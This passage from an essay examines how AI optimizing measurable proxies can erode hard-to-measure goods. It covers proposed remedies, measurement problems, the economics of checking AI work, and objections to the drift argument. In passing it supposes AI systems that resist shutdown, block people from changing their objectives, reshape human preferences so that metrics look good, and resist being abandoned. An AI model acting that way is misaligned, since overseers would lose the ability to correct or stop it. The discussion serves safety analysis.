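Any good that the proxy still omits ends at zero, but each good the company adds to the proxy improves the total. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging AI by its effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would also not let a gain in one make up for an unacceptable loss in another.

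A safeguard like that works well in Neth's example. If both goods start at 3 and officials may not let beauty fall below that level, maximizing happiness gives a total of 6.58, which is 99% of the best possible. But somebody has to notice when beauty falls, and beauty is hard to measure. Ruan and colleagues don't consider their framework ready to serve as an AI's reward function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. At each step, people would include in the proxy the goods that currently yield the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the AI would hold everything else constant. With happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, a small amount of resources adds four times as much value if it goes to beauty instead of happiness, so the AI would move resources to beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible outcome.

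Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that their interactive approach requires an AI that neither changes the world too fast for people to react nor stops them from changing the proxy. Neth raises the more basic objection that, to choose the right goods at each step, people would have to be able to measure every good and know its value, and in that case they wouldn't need a proxy.

### Stopping when things get worse

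Neth considers a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People maximize the best proxy they have, stop if total value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether total value is rising or falling. Officials who started with 3 of each good would stop soon after the total reached 6.58.

The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the first step may do harm. It also fails if an AI resists being switched off, or if the law requires an agency to keep pursuing its target. But its main weakness is that people may not know the direction, and each of the five difficulties affects their ability to know it differently.

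**Delay** hides for a while whether total value is rising or falling, and the damage done in that time depends on the speed of optimization. Suppose officials raise happiness by 0.1 a year once it has passed 3.58, and a fall in total value takes five years to show. By then, happiness is at 4.08 and the total has fallen to 5.7. If they raise happiness by 0.2 a year instead, all the beauty is gone before the fall shows. Slower optimization can therefore make up for slow measurement, and an AI that speeds up optimization makes the same five-year delay more harmful.

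**Diffuseness** makes the direction of an effect hard to see only when there is too little data. Even an effect that works through shared surroundings will show up in a national average, though the average won't show what caused the change.

**Counterfactuality** is more troublesome because the rule requires people to know whether the optimization is helping, but they see only whether the world is getting better or worse. If an economic boom adds 2 to total value and a harmful policy subtracts 1, officials will see a gain and continue the policy. In a recession, they may stop a policy that was helping. Assigning the policy to towns by lottery could show whether to stop, but a country that adopts it everywhere at once has no such comparison.

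Over part of the range, **contestedness** makes it unclear whether things are getting better or worse. Someone who values happiness four times as much as beauty will think the best point is 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty. As happiness rises from 3.32 to 4, this person sees an improvement, while someone who values both goods equally sees a decline, and better data can't show which of them is right. Beyond 4, both see a decline. A government that waited until they agreed things were getting worse would stop late, but it would still avoid the steepest losses.

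**Reactivity** can make decline look like improvement: if the AI changes what people want, they may report that life is getting better when it is getting worse by their earlier standards. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Sam Clarke describes a related problem in which health statistics, life satisfaction and economic output might all look excellent because AI systems were working to raise them, and critics would have only a vague sense that something was wrong.

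A low-stakes indicator is a good defence against gaming, but it can't settle whether people's earlier or later preferences should count.

### What people can afford to check

Even when people could check the results of AI's work, they may not be able to afford it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of checking a task as:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is clear ÷ expert's experience

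Waiting is expensive in this model because someone remains responsible for an error while it goes undetected. Experience reduces this cost by helping experts foresee results, but if doubling experience triples the wage, checking becomes more expensive. By contrast, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage minus the share whose results people can afford to check.

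| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a person | 40 tasks | 30 tasks |
| AI costs more than a person | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 cheaply and people can check 50. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the danger lies in the 30 tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can't check. Even with a gap of zero, many of the tasks AI can do could go unchecked if the tasks people could check were mostly ones that AI couldn't do.

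Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for those 30 tasks anyway, because a firm keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk. They also expect the gap to widen, since computing power grows much faster than the supply of expert time. Automation may even reduce that supply, because people become experts partly by doing the junior work that AI takes over.

This forecast depends heavily on the assumption that human time is the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because both may share blind spots. That danger is real, but people can measure and reduce it, as they can when AI gives medical second opinions. For some tasks, they can also write a reliable automatic test.

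The formula fits delay better than it fits counterfactuality or contestedness, which no amount of waiting resolves.

### Objections to the drift argument

Christiano argued that AI will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Sceptics reply that people usually notice when an optimized answer is absurd. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

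The computer only made recommendations, though, and anybody could see what was wrong with them before eating anything. People have less chance to step in when an AI acts by itself, especially if the harm is slow or hard to trace. The bouillon cubes also illustrate the difficulty Marklund and colleagues describe, since ruling out one absurd answer only led to another.

A stronger objection is that modern AI doesn't work like Dantzig's program. Rohin Shah, in a discussion of his Alignment Newsletter, doubts that a system maximizing a fixed quantity is a good model of AI in general. A chatbot trained on human writing has learned that nobody wants 500 gallons of vinegar. Marklund and colleagues likewise accept that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer changes, so it isn't explicitly maximizing anything. This weakens the case for the most extreme outcomes.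 It does less to rule out gradual drift, because a company that keeps whichever AI earns the most revenue is still optimizing for revenue, even if the AI isn't.

Sceptics also asked why there was so little sign of this failure when companies already used machine learning widely. One answer is that AI still had only a small role in the economy at the time. Clarke also suggests that the usual indicators would look good even if things were going wrong. People who give this second answer should say what evidence would change their minds. Late follow-ups and low-stakes tests are good candidates, because they exposed drift at Facebook and in Kentucky's schools.

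Past targets have had mixed results. Clarke discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments used to track crime and police activity and to decide promotions. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40%. Other successful reforms began at the same time, so Clarke thinks cities may have been safer without the targets. The pressure on academics to publish also does some harm, but Clarke finds it plausible that it does more good.

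Even people who recognize that a target is doing harm may be unable to abandon it. Clarke argues that a firm that gives up AI may lose business to its competitors, and that companies profiting from AI will lobby against restrictions. Society may also come to depend on AI as it now depends on electricity, especially if people stop learning the skills that AI has replaced. Shah, commenting on Clarke's essay, expects this dependence, along with resistance from AI systems themselves, to matter more than competition or lobbying. While a city still has experienced staff, it could limit its dependence by keeping enough of them to run essential services without AI and having them practise doing so for a week every year.
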